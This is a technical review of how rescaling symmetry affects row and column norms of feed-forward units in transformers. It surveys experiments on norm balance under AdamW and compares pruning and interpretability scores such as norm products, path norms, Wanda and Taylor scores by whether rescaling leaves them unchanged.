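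They compared the row norms of models trained with and without multipliers, after dividing each norm by the average for its layer. Gate rows had very similar norms in the ordinary model, but their effective norms varied much more with multipliers. Gate rows can't trade scale with the down columns, so the extra spread isn't just a different split of the same norm product. In longer runs, multipliers raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 30.8% to 32.0% with Adam and from 31.9% to 33.0% with Muon.

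These results suggest that ordinary training holds row norms closer together than would be best for the model. A small difference in norm between two gate rows of an AdamW model may therefore understate the difference between their best scales. But Velikanov and colleagues didn't remove any units, so a broader spread of norms isn't yet evidence that the units with large norms matter more.

Multipliers make the norm of an up row harder to interpret. A row multiplier on the up projection and a column multiplier on the down projection have the same effect, so one can grow while the other shrinks. Velikanov and colleagues saw this in the corresponding pair in attention, where the ratio of the two scales drifted while their product stayed stable. Such drift eventually led to numerical failures. Removing the redundant multipliers made the model slightly worse, so they kept all of them and added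 a weak decay of 0.002. In a model trained this way, the norm of the up row after its multipliers are merged in depends partly on where the drift stopped, but the product of the up-row and down-column norms doesn't.

### Separate magnitude and direction

Hägele and colleagues use the same form, with a gain for each row and each column, but they hold the matrix between the gains at a fixed overall norm and train without weight decay. The optimizer separates the three parts, updates each at its own rate and multiplies them back together after every step. The saved model therefore contains ordinary matrices whose row norms are already the effective norms, except for any normalization gain that still has to be folded in.

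A row's norm depends on more than its row gain. Only the norm of the whole inner matrix is fixed, so its rows can differ in length, and the column gains change those lengths again. In their smaller models, the initialization also sets the typical length of both up rows and down columns in the inner matrix to 1. If the two sets of norms look similar in such a model, the initialization may be the reason, rather than a balance reached during training.

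In their experiments, a model with 181 million parameters and no gains reached nearly the same loss whether they fixed the norm of every row, of every column or only of the whole matrix, so freedom to vary the row norms apparently helped little. But adding learned row and column gains lowered the loss noticeably. A likely explanation is that the usual updates are poor at learning row norms even when nothing constrains them, which agrees with the findings of Velikanov and colleagues. Adding gains to the *nGPT* design also improved it, so differences in scale do seem to help a model, even if they aren't necessary.

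In the sixth layer of the 181-million-parameter model, the gains range from about 0.1 to between 5 and 7, both in the matrix that holds the up and gate rows and in the down projection. This range overstates how much the units differ, because the layers use SwiGLU, in which a gain of 5 on an up row and a gain of 0.2 on the matching down column cancel exactly. Hägele and colleagues overlook this case when they write that only column gains can be redundant, and only when a normalization gain comes before the matrix. To find out how much the units vary, you would have to multiply the norms of each unit's up row and down column.

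| Design | Where the scale sits | What the stored row's norm means |
|---|---|---|
| Weight normalization | one number per row | nothing |
| *nGPT* | a factor per hidden unit, plus step sizes per channel | nothing, it is always 1 |
| Learnable multipliers, before merging | row and column multipliers | mostly the learning rate and decay |
| Learnable multipliers, after merging | the matrix itself | the effective norm |
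| Magnitude and direction, as saved | the matrix itself | the effective norm |

### What to report with a row norm

Someone who wants to reproduce a ranking by row norm needs to know more than the name of the model. A report should state:

- which vectors the norms belong to (up rows, gate rows, down columns or output rows), and whether the score combines several of them
- whether the weights come from the original release or from a compressed version, and which checkpoint they are
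- whether the researcher folded the normalization gain, centered the weights or merged any multipliers, and which version of which library did so
- where the model has normalization layers, and whether the ranking compares units within a layer, between layers or between models
- the optimizer, learning rate and weight decay, if they are public, and which parameters had no decay

Most of this fits into one sentence, such as "We ranked the up rows within layer 12 by their Euclidean norms, computed from the original BF16 weights with the RMSNorm gain folded in." If the weights are published, a reader can recalculate the norms under a different convention and see whether the ranking changes.

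## How closely are the two norms matched in trained transformers?

If a unit's up row and down column always had the same norm, it would hardly matter which one a researcher measured. An L2 penalty makes the two norms equal at its optimum, but most language models are trained with AdamW, which doesn't guarantee this, so how closely they match has to be measured. Ding compared the two norms unit by unit in small Llama-style models.

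Each of these 6-layer models has 70 million parameters. Ding trained them on Wikipedia articles with AdamW and applied a weight decay of 0.1 to every parameter, including the normalization gains. Twelve runs lasted 5,000 steps and used four versions of the text. The tokens were either in their original order or shuffled, and training either made a single pass through the text or repeated a smaller block 64 times. Nine other runs lasted 30,000 steps and used the ordinary text.

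### Long up rows go with long down columns

Ding divides the length of each up row by the median length in its matrix and takes the logarithm, then does the same for the down columns. Ding calls the sum of a unit's two logarithms its gain and their difference its balance. This gain is unrelated to the normalization gain.

The gain measures the product of a unit's two norms and the balance measures their ratio, both relative to the rest of the layer. If both vectors are 10% longer than their medians, each logarithm is about 0.095, so the gain is 0.19 and the balance is zero. If the up row is 1.1 times its median and the down column is its median divided by 1.1, the gain is zero and the balance is 0.19.

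If the two norms varied independently, the gain and the balance would have the same variance across units. At initialization, the two variances were within 3% of each other. After 5,000 steps, the variance of the gain was about 25 times that of the balance, and in the longer runs it was 12 to 14 times as large at 30,000 steps. When Ding paired rows with the down columns of other units in the same layer, the ratio went back to about 1, so the match is between the row and column of the same unit.

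Gate rows behaved differently. These are the correlations between the logarithms of the norms:

| Vectors of the same unit | At initialization | After 5,000 steps | After 30,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up row and down column | about 0 | 0.93 | about 0.90 |
| Gate row and down column | about 0 | 0.93 | about 0.35 |

Ding compares each vector with the median for its own matrix, so these figures show that the norms vary together, but not that they are equal. In one of the long runs, however, the typical weight in each matrix started at the same size and grew by a factor of about 2.6. Up rows and down columns both have 512 weights in these models, so their typical norms were about equal too.

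At step 800, the norms in each matrix had a standard deviation of 10 to 13% across units. By step 30,000, this had fallen to about 4% for up rows and 3% for down columns, only slightly more than at random initialization. Unlike at initialization, the units with longer up rows now also had longer down columns.

Ranking units by the up-row norm alone loses little in these models. Given the correlation of 0.90 and the similar spreads, the logarithm of the up-row norm has a correlation of about 0.97 with the logarithm of the norm product. If the two norms were independent, the correlation would be about 0.71. But Ding did not fold in the normalization gains, and doing so could easily change the order when norms differ by a few percent.

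### Why the norms match

Ding calls the feed-forward match an empirical observation because theory predicts balance for a plain product of two matrices, which a gated layer is not. But the balance theorem also covers the up row and down column of a SwiGLU unit, which weakens this objection. A better reason for caution is that the theorem assumes an L2 penalty, while these runs used AdamW.

AdamW's equilibrium accounts for the typical norm. With Ding's learning-rate schedule, the random-walk calculation gives a norm of about 1.12 at the end of training, and the growth Ding measured implies about 1.16. But the random walk doesn't explain why the same units have large norms in both matrices, since independent noise would produce large norms in different units.

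A likely explanation is that u·∂L/∂u equals d·∂L/∂d on every batch, which is the identity behind the conservation law. Whenever the loss gradient lengthens an up row, it therefore also lengthens the matching down column. AdamW changes how much the gradient lengthens or shortens each one, but in most cases it probably doesn't change which of the two happens. If the gradient steadily lengthens a unit's weights, both norms would then grow, even without an L2 penalty. Ding did not test this explanation.

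Scale can't be moved exactly between a gate row and the down column, yet after 5,000 steps their norms matched as closely as those of up rows and down columns. This match may be left over from the start of training, when gate values are small. With Ding's initialization, a typical gate value starts near 0.45. SiLU is nearly linear for small values, so rescaling any one of the three vectors can be nearly offset by rescaling another. The match also depends on the training text, since the correlation between gate-row and down-column norms was only 0.66 in the runs that made a single pass over shuffled tokens.

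Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, found that in Llama 2 7B most query rows have nearly the same norm as the matching key rows, and most value rows have nearly the same norm as the matching columns of the attention output matrix. Their measurement doesn't cover the feed-forward layers.

The same researchers trained a small attention-only transformer with AdamW and found that the mismatch between paired matrices shrank toward zero, and did so faster with stronger weight decay.

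### Editing a frozen checkpoint

To find out whether the differences between units matter, Ding edited one of the 30,000-step models and measured its loss without training it further. The test text was two samples from the training data, each with 48 sequences of 512 tokens. Every edit changed all six layers and left the gate rows unchanged.

The first edit removed the differences in balance by rescaling the units until all those in a layer had the same ratio of up-row norm to down-column norm. The loss changed by at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ nats per token, which is rounding error. (A nat is the unit of loss when the calculation uses natural logarithms.)

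The second edit equalized the gain. Ding multiplied both vectors of each unit by the same number, chosen to give every unit in a layer the same norm product, and then restored the overall norm of each matrix. This changes the size of each unit's output but not its direction. The loss rose by 0.010 nats on one sample and 0.016 on the other, raising perplexity by 1.0% and 1.6%.

The rise in loss is small partly because the norm products were already similar, with a standard deviation of about 7%. Flattening the matched query and key rows raised the loss by 0.143 and 0.164 nats, but their norm products varied by about 27%. Relative to the squared spread of the norm products, the feed-forward edit raised the loss at least as much as the attention edit did. This comparison is tentative because the feed-forward figure differed considerably between the two samples.

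The trained pattern of norm products also seems useful to the model. Random changes of about the same overall size did only a third to a half as much damage as flattening. Ding then shuffled the gains among units, scaling the changes down to match the size of the flattening edit. This did 65 to 69% as much damage as flattening, close to what Ding expected from partly flattening the gains and adding random changes. The shuffle therefore gives no further evidence that it matters which unit receives which gain.

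Ding also sorted the units into tenths by gain and flattened one tenth at a time:

| Units flattened | Rise in loss, first sample | Rise in loss, second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 47% of the full effect | 53% of the full effect |
| Highest tenth | 24% of the full effect | 28% of the full effect |

Ding had predicted that the highest tenth would matter most. That was true of the attention pairs but not of the feed-forward units. Part of the difference arose because the lowest units were further from the median, so the edit changed them more. After Ding adjusted for this, the lowest tenth still had 1.2 to 1.4 times the effect expected from its share of the total change.

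Flattening the lowest tenth makes those units write more, by very roughly 15%, and amplifying a unit can do quite different damage from removing it, so these results don't show that units with small norm products are the important ones. Ding warns against using the results as a general ranking of units or as a criterion for pruning. They also come from one checkpoint of one training run.

### What happens when training continues

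Ding's balance edit didn't change the loss, but it would probably have changed any further training, because AdamW's step size doesn't adjust to the vector's length.

Kim measured the consequences by multiplying the up projections in layer ℓ by e^(sℓ), counting layers from zero, and dividing the down projections by the same factor. All the units in a layer got the same factor, so the edit didn't change the ranking by norm within any layer.

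In one set of experiments, Kim rescaled only the feed-forward layers of SwiGLU models before training them for 30,000 steps with AdamW. The 12-layer model has 25.5 million parameters and the 48-layer model has 63.3 million. Kim also trained versions while equalizing the norms of the two matrices every 100 steps and adding a small penalty on any mismatch.

| Layers | Largest factor | Perplexity | Perplexity with rebalancing | Largest norm ratio at the start | Largest norm ratio near the end |
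|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 (no edit) | 31.79 | 31.88 | about 1 | 1.06 |
| 12 | 3 | 31.98 | 31.80 | 9 | 1.21 |
| 12 | 9 | 32.48 | 31.77 | 81 | 2.05 |
| 12 | 27 | 33.37 | 31.85 | 735 | 5.4 |
| 48 | 1 (no edit) | 28.48 | 28.42 | about 1 | 1.05 |
| 48 | 12,000 | 63.24 | 28.46 | 150 million | 6,000 |

The norm ratios compare whole matrices in the layer with the largest mismatch. Each row of the table comes from a single random seed, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little. But the rescaled models did steadily worse as the factor grew, and rebalancing reversed nearly all of the decline. A factor of 9 raised perplexity by about 2%, while the much larger factor in the 48-layer model more than doubled it.

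The last two columns also help show whether AdamW restores balance. In the 12-layer model, weight decay and AdamW's updates together reduced the largest ratio from 81 to about 2. Kim argues that weight decay doesn't restore balance, and it can't without those updates.

The random-walk calculation predicts this recovery closely. Using only the learning-rate schedule, decay, initial weight size and rescaling factor, it gives final ratios of about 2.0, 5.3 and 5,900 for the three largest edits, compared with measured ratios of 2.05, 5.4 and 6,000. The mismatch between whole matrices therefore seems to fade at a rate that depends on the training settings and hardly at all on the text.

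Kim also rescaled the attention and feed-forward pairs together before training, with s = 0.2:

| Parameters | Layers | Largest factor | Perplexity, no edit | Perplexity, rescaled | Perplexity, rescaled with rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 million | 12 | 9 | 20.83 | 21.58 | 20.80 |
| 123.8 million | 24 | 99 | 19.86 | 41.12 | 19.96 |
| 296.7 million | 32 | 490 | 25.51 | 111.45 | 25.64 |
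| 1.2 billion | 22 | 67 | 23.81 | 221.24 | 23.70 |

The first row averages seven seeds, the next two average three each, and the last is a single run. The number of layers determines the largest rescaling factor, and the learning rate and length of training also differ, so these results don't show that larger models are more sensitive to rescaling. They also don't show how much of the damage comes from the feed-forward layers, because Kim changed the attention weights too.

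Rescaling a partly trained model also does damage, as Kim found in an experiment with a 123.8-million-parameter model. Kim discarded AdamW's running averages at the restart, as often happens when someone downloads a model and trains it further. In the 31-million-parameter model, the same kind of edit raised perplexity by 0.28 points with a fresh optimizer, but by only 0.06 when Kim kept the running averages and converted them to the new scales. The two comparisons also used different learning-rate schedules, so the averages may not explain the whole difference.

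Rescaling a model changes its later training but doesn't always make it worse. After Kim rescaled the attention weights of the smallest GPT-2 and trained it for 30 more steps, its average loss was 0.011 nats lower than that of the unedited copy. When a model is rescaled to make its norms easier to interpret, though, it's still better to keep the original weights for further training.

### Larger models

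Without deliberate rescaling, the norms of the up and down projections in Kim's models stayed nearly equal. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, they differed by less than 4% in every layer at the end of training. Rebalancing such models hardly helped. In the 31-million-parameter model, it lowered perplexity only from 20.83 to 20.81.

Kim also surveyed public models, including Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Mistral 7B and Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B. For each layer, the survey compares the typical size of a weight in the whole up projection with that in the whole down projection. The ratios in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 3B differed from those in the base model by at most 0.02%, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning has little effect on the relative scale of the two matrices.

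Other work on public models also compares whole matrices. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) reports that the two feed-forward matrices have norms of the same order in Phi-2 and GPT-J. Both models use GELU, so multiplying an up row by a factor and dividing its down column by the same factor does not exactly preserve the layer's output. An AI Alignment Forum post, *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, describes an earlier comparison of transformers in which the norms of the down projections grew with depth while those of the up projections stayed steady, so the ratio between them changed from layer to layer.

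The up and down matrices can have equal norms even when the norms within each unit differ. Suppose a layer has two units, one with an up-row norm of 1 and a down-column norm of 3, and the other with norms of 3 and 1. Both matrices have a Frobenius norm of √10, but neither unit is balanced. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compares the directions of a unit's weights using cosine similarity, which doesn't show whether their norms match.

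A short search found no published unit-by-unit comparison of up-row and down-column norms in a large public SwiGLU model. The best direct evidence is therefore Ding's, from models about a hundredth the size of Llama 2 7B. The comparison would need only a weight file and a short script to calculate, for each layer, the median ratio of the two norms and the correlation between their logarithms. It would use the weights as released, without folding, because weight decay acts on the stored weights.

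## Which measures does rescaling leave unchanged?

Up rows and down columns may not have matching norms in large models, so it is safer to rank units with a measure that doesn't depend on how a unit's scale is split between the two. You can check a measure by multiplying the up row by c, dividing the down column by c, and seeing whether the score changes.

A score can pass this check and still depend on two other arbitrary choices. The first is how scale is divided between the normalization gain and the weights that follow it. The second is a common factor on every down column, either in one layer followed by a normalization layer or in the whole model. The common factor does less harm because it changes all the scores in a layer in the same proportion, which preserves their order.

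### Products of norms

The simplest invariant measure is the norm product:

(c‖u‖)(‖d‖/c) = ‖u‖‖d‖

The norm product also limits the length of the vector a unit can write. In a ReLU layer without biases, the unit's value is at most ‖u‖‖x‖. After folding, RMSNorm gives x the length √n, so the vector the unit writes is never longer than √n times its norm product. A unit may never come close to that limit, though. With a large negative bias, it can have a huge norm product and never fire. Replacing ‖u‖ with √(‖u‖² + b²) keeps the score invariant, because the bias scales with the up row. But it makes this problem worse, because the bias that keeps the unit from firing now raises its score.

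For squared ReLU the invariant product is ‖u‖²‖d‖, since the down column shrinks by c².

In a gated layer, you can also include the gate norm and use ‖g‖‖u‖‖d‖. Rescaling u and d against each other doesn't change g, so this product and ‖u‖‖d‖ are both invariant, and you can't choose between them by symmetry alone. You can in a bilinear layer, because the gate row can also be rescaled against the other two, and only the product of all three norms is invariant.

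SwiGLU is similar enough to a bilinear layer to give some reason for including the gate row's norm. For many gate values, doubling the gate row and halving the down column barely changes the output. The product of all three norms is the same before and after this change, while ‖u‖‖d‖ is halved. But a longer gate row can also mean a smaller output. Swish(−2) is about −0.24 and Swish(−4) is about −0.07, so if a unit's gate value is usually −2, doubling its gate row usually shrinks its output.

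Some scores are not invariant. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) prunes gated layers using the peak-to-peak size of each unit's incoming weights, from both the gate row and the up row. Multiplying an up row by 10 and dividing the matching down column by 10 leaves the layer's output unchanged, but the up row's range becomes ten times as wide, so the score can rise. A product of norms isn't necessarily invariant either. For example, ‖g‖‖u‖ leaves out the down column, so multiplying the up row by c also multiplies the score by c.

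### Paths through a unit

You can also score the paths a signal takes through the layer. The weight of the path from input channel j through hidden unit i to output channel k is the product DₖᵢUᵢⱼ. Rescaling unit i multiplies one factor by c and divides the other by c, so every path weight stays the same.

The path norm that Gonon and colleagues use is the sum of the absolute weights of all paths. The path-magnitude of a single weight is the part of that sum that runs through it. For one ReLU layer without biases, the path-magnitude of Uᵢⱼ is |Uᵢⱼ|‖dᵢ‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries. All the paths through unit i add up to

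‖uᵢ‖₁ ‖dᵢ‖₁

The path version is also a product of norms, but it uses the L1 norm instead of the Euclidean norm. In the toy layer it gives 0.7, 3 and 12, while the Euclidean version gives 0.5, 2.24 and 7.21, so the order is the same. The order can differ when some units spread their weights more evenly than others. For example, suppose two units both have the down column (1, 0), and their up rows are (3, 4) and (5.5, 0). The first unit scores higher on the path version, 7 to 5.5, but lower on the Euclidean version, 5 to 5.5.

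Deleting a set of weights changes the network's output by at most the sum of their path-magnitudes, multiplied by the largest absolute input or by 1, whichever is greater. Path-magnitudes are also quick to compute, because multiplying each weight by the derivative of the path norm gives all the scores at once. For ResNet-18 this took 32 milliseconds, compared with 3.2 for plain magnitudes.

The theory covers ReLU networks with pooling and skip connections but not attention. In a transformer, you can therefore apply the guarantee to a single ReLU feed-forward layer, but it doesn't cover how later layers affect the error.

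### A matrix for each output row

An output row collects from every hidden unit, so one product of two norms can't describe it. For gated layers, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, define a matrix for output row k:

Uₖ = Σᵢ Dₖᵢ gᵢuᵢᵀ

Each gᵢuᵢᵀ is an n × n matrix whose entries are each the product of one gate weight and one up weight. Rescaling unit i multiplies uᵢ by c and divides Dₖᵢ by c, so the unit's term in Uₖ, Dₖᵢgᵢuᵢᵀ, doesn't change. Despite the notation, Uₖ isn't part of the up projection U.

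If the gate had no nonlinearity, channel k would receive exactly xᵀUₖx. With Swish, this expression is only a rough description, because the gate's output isn't proportional to its input.

The size of Uₖ is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. You can calculate it without building the matrix:

‖Uₖ‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Dₖᵢ Dₖⱼ Kᵢⱼ, with Kᵢⱼ = (gᵢ·gⱼ)(uᵢ·uⱼ)

The formula works because multiplying gᵢuᵢᵀ and gⱼuⱼᵀ entry by entry and summing gives (gᵢ·gⱼ)(uᵢ·uⱼ). All the output rows in a layer share the same K, which is a Gram matrix. In Kim's 1.2-billion-parameter model, K would have about 30 million entries per layer.

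Take a layer with two hidden units:

- unit 1: g = (1, 0), u = (2, 0), and it writes to channel k with weight 1
- unit 2: g = (1, 1), u = (1, 0), and it writes to channel k with weight −1

Then K₁₁ = 4, K₂₂ = 2 and K₁₂ = 2, so ‖Uₖ‖² = 4 + 2 − 2 × 2 = 2. Doubling u₁ and halving unit 1's output weight changes the output row from (1, −1) to (0.5, −1), and its norm falls from 1.41 to 1.12. But K₁₁ rises to 16 and K₁₂ to 4, so ‖Uₖ‖² = 0.25 × 16 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 2, as before.

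The cross terms affect ‖Uₖ‖². If unit 2's original output weight were 1 instead of −1, the two units would reinforce each other and ‖Uₖ‖² would be 10, but the row's norm and the sum of the diagonal terms, which is 6, would not change. The diagonal sum is also invariant under rescaling, but because it leaves out the cross terms, which can be large, Tzanakakis and colleagues use it only to check their approach against rows already known to matter.

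They also measure how concentrated Uₖ is:

q₁ = σ₁² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

Here the σ's are the singular values of Uₖ, and σ₁ is the largest. If q₁ is 1, Uₖ is the outer product of two vectors. Multiplying an output row by a constant changes ‖Uₖ‖ but not q₁.

For a plain ReLU layer, the corresponding object is Σᵢ Dₖᵢuᵢ, row k of the matrix product DU. It describes what channel k would receive if every unit were active. Comparing rows in either kind of layer requires first folding in the normalization gain.

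### Measuring what a unit writes

None of these scores shows how often a unit fires. Let h be the unit's value on a token: σ(u·x + b) in a plain layer, or the gate output times the up value in a gated one. The unit writes the vector hd, whose length is |h|‖d‖. Over a sample of text, its typical contribution is

√(mean of h²) × ‖d‖

Rescaling multiplies a neuron's activation h by c and divides its output weight vector d by c, so the product hd doesn't change. With squared ReLU, the factor is c² instead of c, and the product is still unchanged. Moving scale between the normalization gain and the input weights doesn't change h, so the gain doesn't need to be folded into the weights before computing the product.

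*WINA* (2025) applies this idea token by token to make models run faster. It scores each input of a matrix by its size times the norm of the matching column, and skips inputs with low scores. On the down projection, this score is |h|‖d‖, which rescaling leaves unchanged. An earlier method, TEAL, scores inputs by size alone, so rescaling can change which units it skips. WINA's score would not be invariant on the up projection, where each column holds one weight from every hidden unit, because rescaling the units would change the column norms by different proportions.

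Activation size without the down-column norm depends on an arbitrary choice. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, makes this point about hidden activations in general: they change between networks that compute the same function. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, proves it for variance-based pruning, which removes the units whose values vary least and adds their average contribution to the next bias. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by c multiplies the variance of its value by c², so suitable factors can put all units with nonzero variance in any order. The invariant alternative is

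Var(h) ‖d‖²

because the down column contributes a factor of 1/c². Asiaee confirmed this on a small image classifier by rescaling its units at random. Selecting half of the units by variance then agreed with the original selection no better than chance, while the invariant score selected exactly the same units.

If you replace a unit's value h with a constant a, the layer's output is wrong by (h − a)d. The average squared error is smallest when a is the mean of h, and it then equals this score, Var(h)‖d‖². Setting the unit to zero gives an average squared error of E[h²]‖d‖², where E[h²] is the mean of h². In the middle of a transformer, both errors measure damage to the layer's output, not to the final prediction.

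### Why Wanda is safe

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, present a method called Wanda that deletes individual weights. Its score for the weight connecting input j to output i is

|Wᵢⱼ| ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the summed squares of input j over some sample text. In each row of the matrix, Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores.

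The inputs to the down projection are the hidden units' values. Rescaling divides each weight in unit j's column by c and multiplies ‖Xⱼ‖ by c, so the scores don't change. The squared scores in a down column add up to the number of tokens times the square of the unit's typical contribution.

Rescaling changes Wanda's scores on the up projection, because it multiplies a whole up row by c while the row's inputs stay the same. But it multiplies every score in that row by the same factor, and Wanda compares weights only within a row, so it still deletes the same weights. If Wanda compared weights across the whole matrix, a unit with an enlarged up row would keep more of its weights and other units would keep fewer.

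Sun and colleagues designed Wanda to compare weights within each row because this worked better for language models, though they found no similar benefit in image classifiers. The protection against rescaling seems to be a lucky side effect. Moving the normalization gain into the weights doesn't change Wanda's scores either, since each weight is multiplied by the same factor that its input is divided by.

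SparseGPT, an older pruning method, accounts for correlations between inputs by dividing each squared weight by a diagonal entry of (XᵀX + ωI)⁻¹, where ω is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. With ω = 0, this score would be invariant on the down projection. A positive ω makes the invariance only approximate, because it adds the same amount to the squared size of every input, whatever its scale.

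You can measure a whole output row by the number it produces. Tzanakakis and colleagues define a row's activation ratio as its largest absolute output over a sample text, divided by the median of these maxima in the layer. They accept rows with a ratio of at least 5 as candidates for closer study. Rescaling hidden units can't change this ratio because it doesn't change the layer's output. Dividing by the median also cancels any factor common to all the rows' outputs.

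### Scores that use the loss

A unit may write large vectors that later layers ignore. The gradient of the loss takes those layers into account, at least for small changes. Multiply each weight in the up row by its gradient and add up the results:

s = u·∂L/∂u

If u becomes c times longer, its gradient becomes c times smaller, so s stays the same. In a SwiGLU layer, s also equals d·∂L/∂d, by the identity behind the conservation law. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) proves that the incoming and outgoing sums are also equal for units with ReLU and similar activations, counting the bias among the incoming weights. In both cases, measuring either side of the unit gives the same value. With squared ReLU, the sum over the incoming weights is twice the sum over the down column.

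Multiplying the down column by 1 − ε changes the loss by about −εs when ε is small. Setting ε to 1 removes the unit, so −s is a rough estimate of the resulting change in loss, called a first-order Taylor estimate.

Training drives the average gradient toward zero, so s can be tiny even for an important unit. Tanaka and colleagues list methods that keep positive and negative values from canceling. SNIP multiplies each weight by its gradient and takes the absolute value of the product, while Taylor-FO squares the product. Rescaling doesn't change these scores because it doesn't change any of the products, but the totals for the up row and the down column may no longer be equal.

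Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *High-Fidelity Pruning for Large Language Models*, object to the loss used in Taylor scores. The usual loss depends only on the probability of one next token, so the score ignores changes in how the model divides the remaining probability among the other tokens. This objection concerns what the score measures and is unrelated to rescaling.

Optimal Brain Damage scores a weight w by ½hw², where h here is the second derivative of the loss with respect to w. Multiplying w by c divides h by c², so the score doesn't change. But calculating these derivatives exactly takes a lot of computation, and a common shortcut estimates them all from one random vector of plus and minus signs. Gonon and colleagues show that the shortcut is not invariant, because it mixes in terms that involve pairs of weights with different scales. The estimates changed under rescaling in all their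 experiments. Averaging over many random vectors would make the unwanted terms cancel.

Another method, GraSP, scores each weight by multiplying it by the corresponding entry of the product of the second-derivative matrix and the gradient. Rescaling can change this score even when the derivatives are exact, because the score for one weight includes the gradients of other weights, whose scale factors don't cancel.

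Rescaling doesn't change the loss measured after ablating a unit, because removing the unit from a rescaled model gives a rescaled version of the original model without that unit. The same is true if you halve the unit's contribution instead of removing it.

You have to specify how you remove the unit. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) sets the down column to zero, which leaves the layer's input and all its other hidden units unchanged. Setting the up row to zero has the same effect in an ordinary SwiGLU layer, but not in a GELU layer with biases, where the unit still adds σ(b)d to the layer's output on every token. In gpt-oss, a unit whose up row is zero still has an up value of b + 1.

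For output rows, Tzanakakis and colleagues multiply the row by 1 − ε, with ε = 0.5 or 1, and divide the rise in loss by the original loss.

### Scores that depend only on shape

Some measures drop the length of a vector altogether. Stahlberg and Kumar (2025), in *The Role of Outgoing Connection Heterogeneity in Feedforward Layers*, turn each down column into a set of proportions and calculate their entropy:

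rⱼ = |dⱼ| / Σₖ |dₖ|, entropy = −Σⱼ rⱼ log rⱼ

Dividing d by c doesn't change the proportions of its entries, so their entropy stays the same. Entropy is zero when a unit writes to only one channel and highest when it writes equally to all of them. The toy layer's down columns (0.1, 0), (1, 2) and (5, 1) have entropies of 0, 0.64 and 0.45. Stahlberg and Kumar remove the units with the highest entropy first, so they would start with unit 2.

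The entropy score is the same for the columns (1, 2) and (0.000001, 0.000002), so a unit that adds almost nothing to the residual stream can still count as important. Gemma 2, one of the model families studied, also multiplies each channel by its own gain after the feed-forward layer, so the entropy of the stored column can differ from the entropy of what the unit adds to the residual stream.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, measure shape across the vocabulary. They take the dot product of a weight vector with every token's vector, as Miller and Neo did for "an", and calculate the kurtosis of the resulting numbers z:

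mean of (z − z̄)⁴ / (mean of (z − z̄)²)²

Here z̄ is the average of z. Multiplying the weight vector by c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by c⁴, so the kurtosis doesn't change. With four tokens, the values (4, 0, 0, 0) have a kurtosis of 2.33 and (2, 2, 0, 0) have a kurtosis of 1. A high value therefore means the unit acts strongly on a few tokens.

Avrahamy and colleagues treat high kurtosis as a sign that a direction encodes a single concept, and they use it to split one unit's weights into several such directions. To test this, they looked at units that other researchers had linked to a single concept. The median unit of this kind had a higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen units in the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. A unit can have a clear meaning without being important, so this is evidence about interpretability only.

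The entropy of a down column depends on the choice of channels, but the kurtosis of its dot products with the token vectors doesn't. Once an RMSNorm model's gains are folded into its weights, you can rotate the residual stream without changing any predictions, if you also rotate everything that reads from it or writes to it. A down column of (5, 0) could become (3, 4), which has the same length but a higher entropy. The token vectors rotate too, so the dot products and their kurtosis stay the same. Sums of absolute weights, as in the path norm, also change under rotation. The original channels may still be special, because Adam adjusts the weights for each one separately, but that needs a separate argument.

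### Balance first, then read the norm

An alternative to an invariant formula is to convert every model to the same standard form before measuring it. For ReLU and SwiGLU units, the balanced version is one such form, and ranking the units by their norms in that version gives the same order as ranking them by the norm product.

For output rows, balancing does give something new. The squared norm of output row k becomes

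Σᵢ Dₖᵢ² ‖uᵢ‖ / ‖dᵢ‖

which no rescaling of hidden units can change. But other standard forms are equally legitimate. You could instead give every up row length 1, or follow Gonon and colleagues and make the absolute incoming weights of each unit add up to 1.

The choice of scaling can change how output rows rank by norm. Suppose three units have up rows of norm 1. The first writes only to channel 1, with weight 3, and the other two write only to channel 2, each with weight 2. The output rows for channels 1 and 2 have norms of 3 and 2.83. Balancing each unit, so that its up row and its output weights have equal norm, changes the weights to 1.73 for the first unit and 1.41 for the others. The output rows then have norms of 1.73 and 2, so channel 2 now ranks first.

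Terin proposes to encourage balance during training by adding a penalty to the loss:

(λ/m) Σᵢ (log‖uᵢ‖ − log‖dᵢ‖)²

The paper calls this a soft gauge-fixing penalty, after the physics term for choosing one of many equivalent versions. Unlike weight decay, the penalty is zero for any balanced unit, however large its weights are.

In the paper's small curve-fitting experiment, a weak penalty made little difference to accuracy. With λ = 0.05 the validation error was 0.5156, compared with 0.5169 without a penalty, and results varied by about 0.004 between runs. With λ = 0.5 the error rose to 0.63. A penalty of 0.2 kept training stable at a learning rate that was otherwise too high, but the error was larger than without the penalty.

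Terin writes that the penalty leaves the network's function unchanged, but following its gradient generally changes the function. For a unit with norms of 1 and 4, gradient flow on the penalty alone adds to one squared norm exactly what it takes from the other. Both norms end at √8.5, or about 2.92, so their product rises from 4 to 8.5. During training, the loss would oppose this change. Rescaling the units directly is better for measuring a finished model because it preserves the function exactly. In this example, it makes both norms 2.

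### The measures compared

In this table, "same" means rescaling doesn't change the score. "Fold first" means the score depends on where the normalization gain is stored unless you first fold the gain into the weights. "Common factor" means rescaling multiplies all the scores in a layer by the same number.

| Measure | Scale moves between u and d | Scale moves into or out of the gain | All down columns grow together |
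|---|---|---|---|
| Up-row norm | changes | fold first | same |
| Norm product, with or without the gate | same | fold first | common factor |
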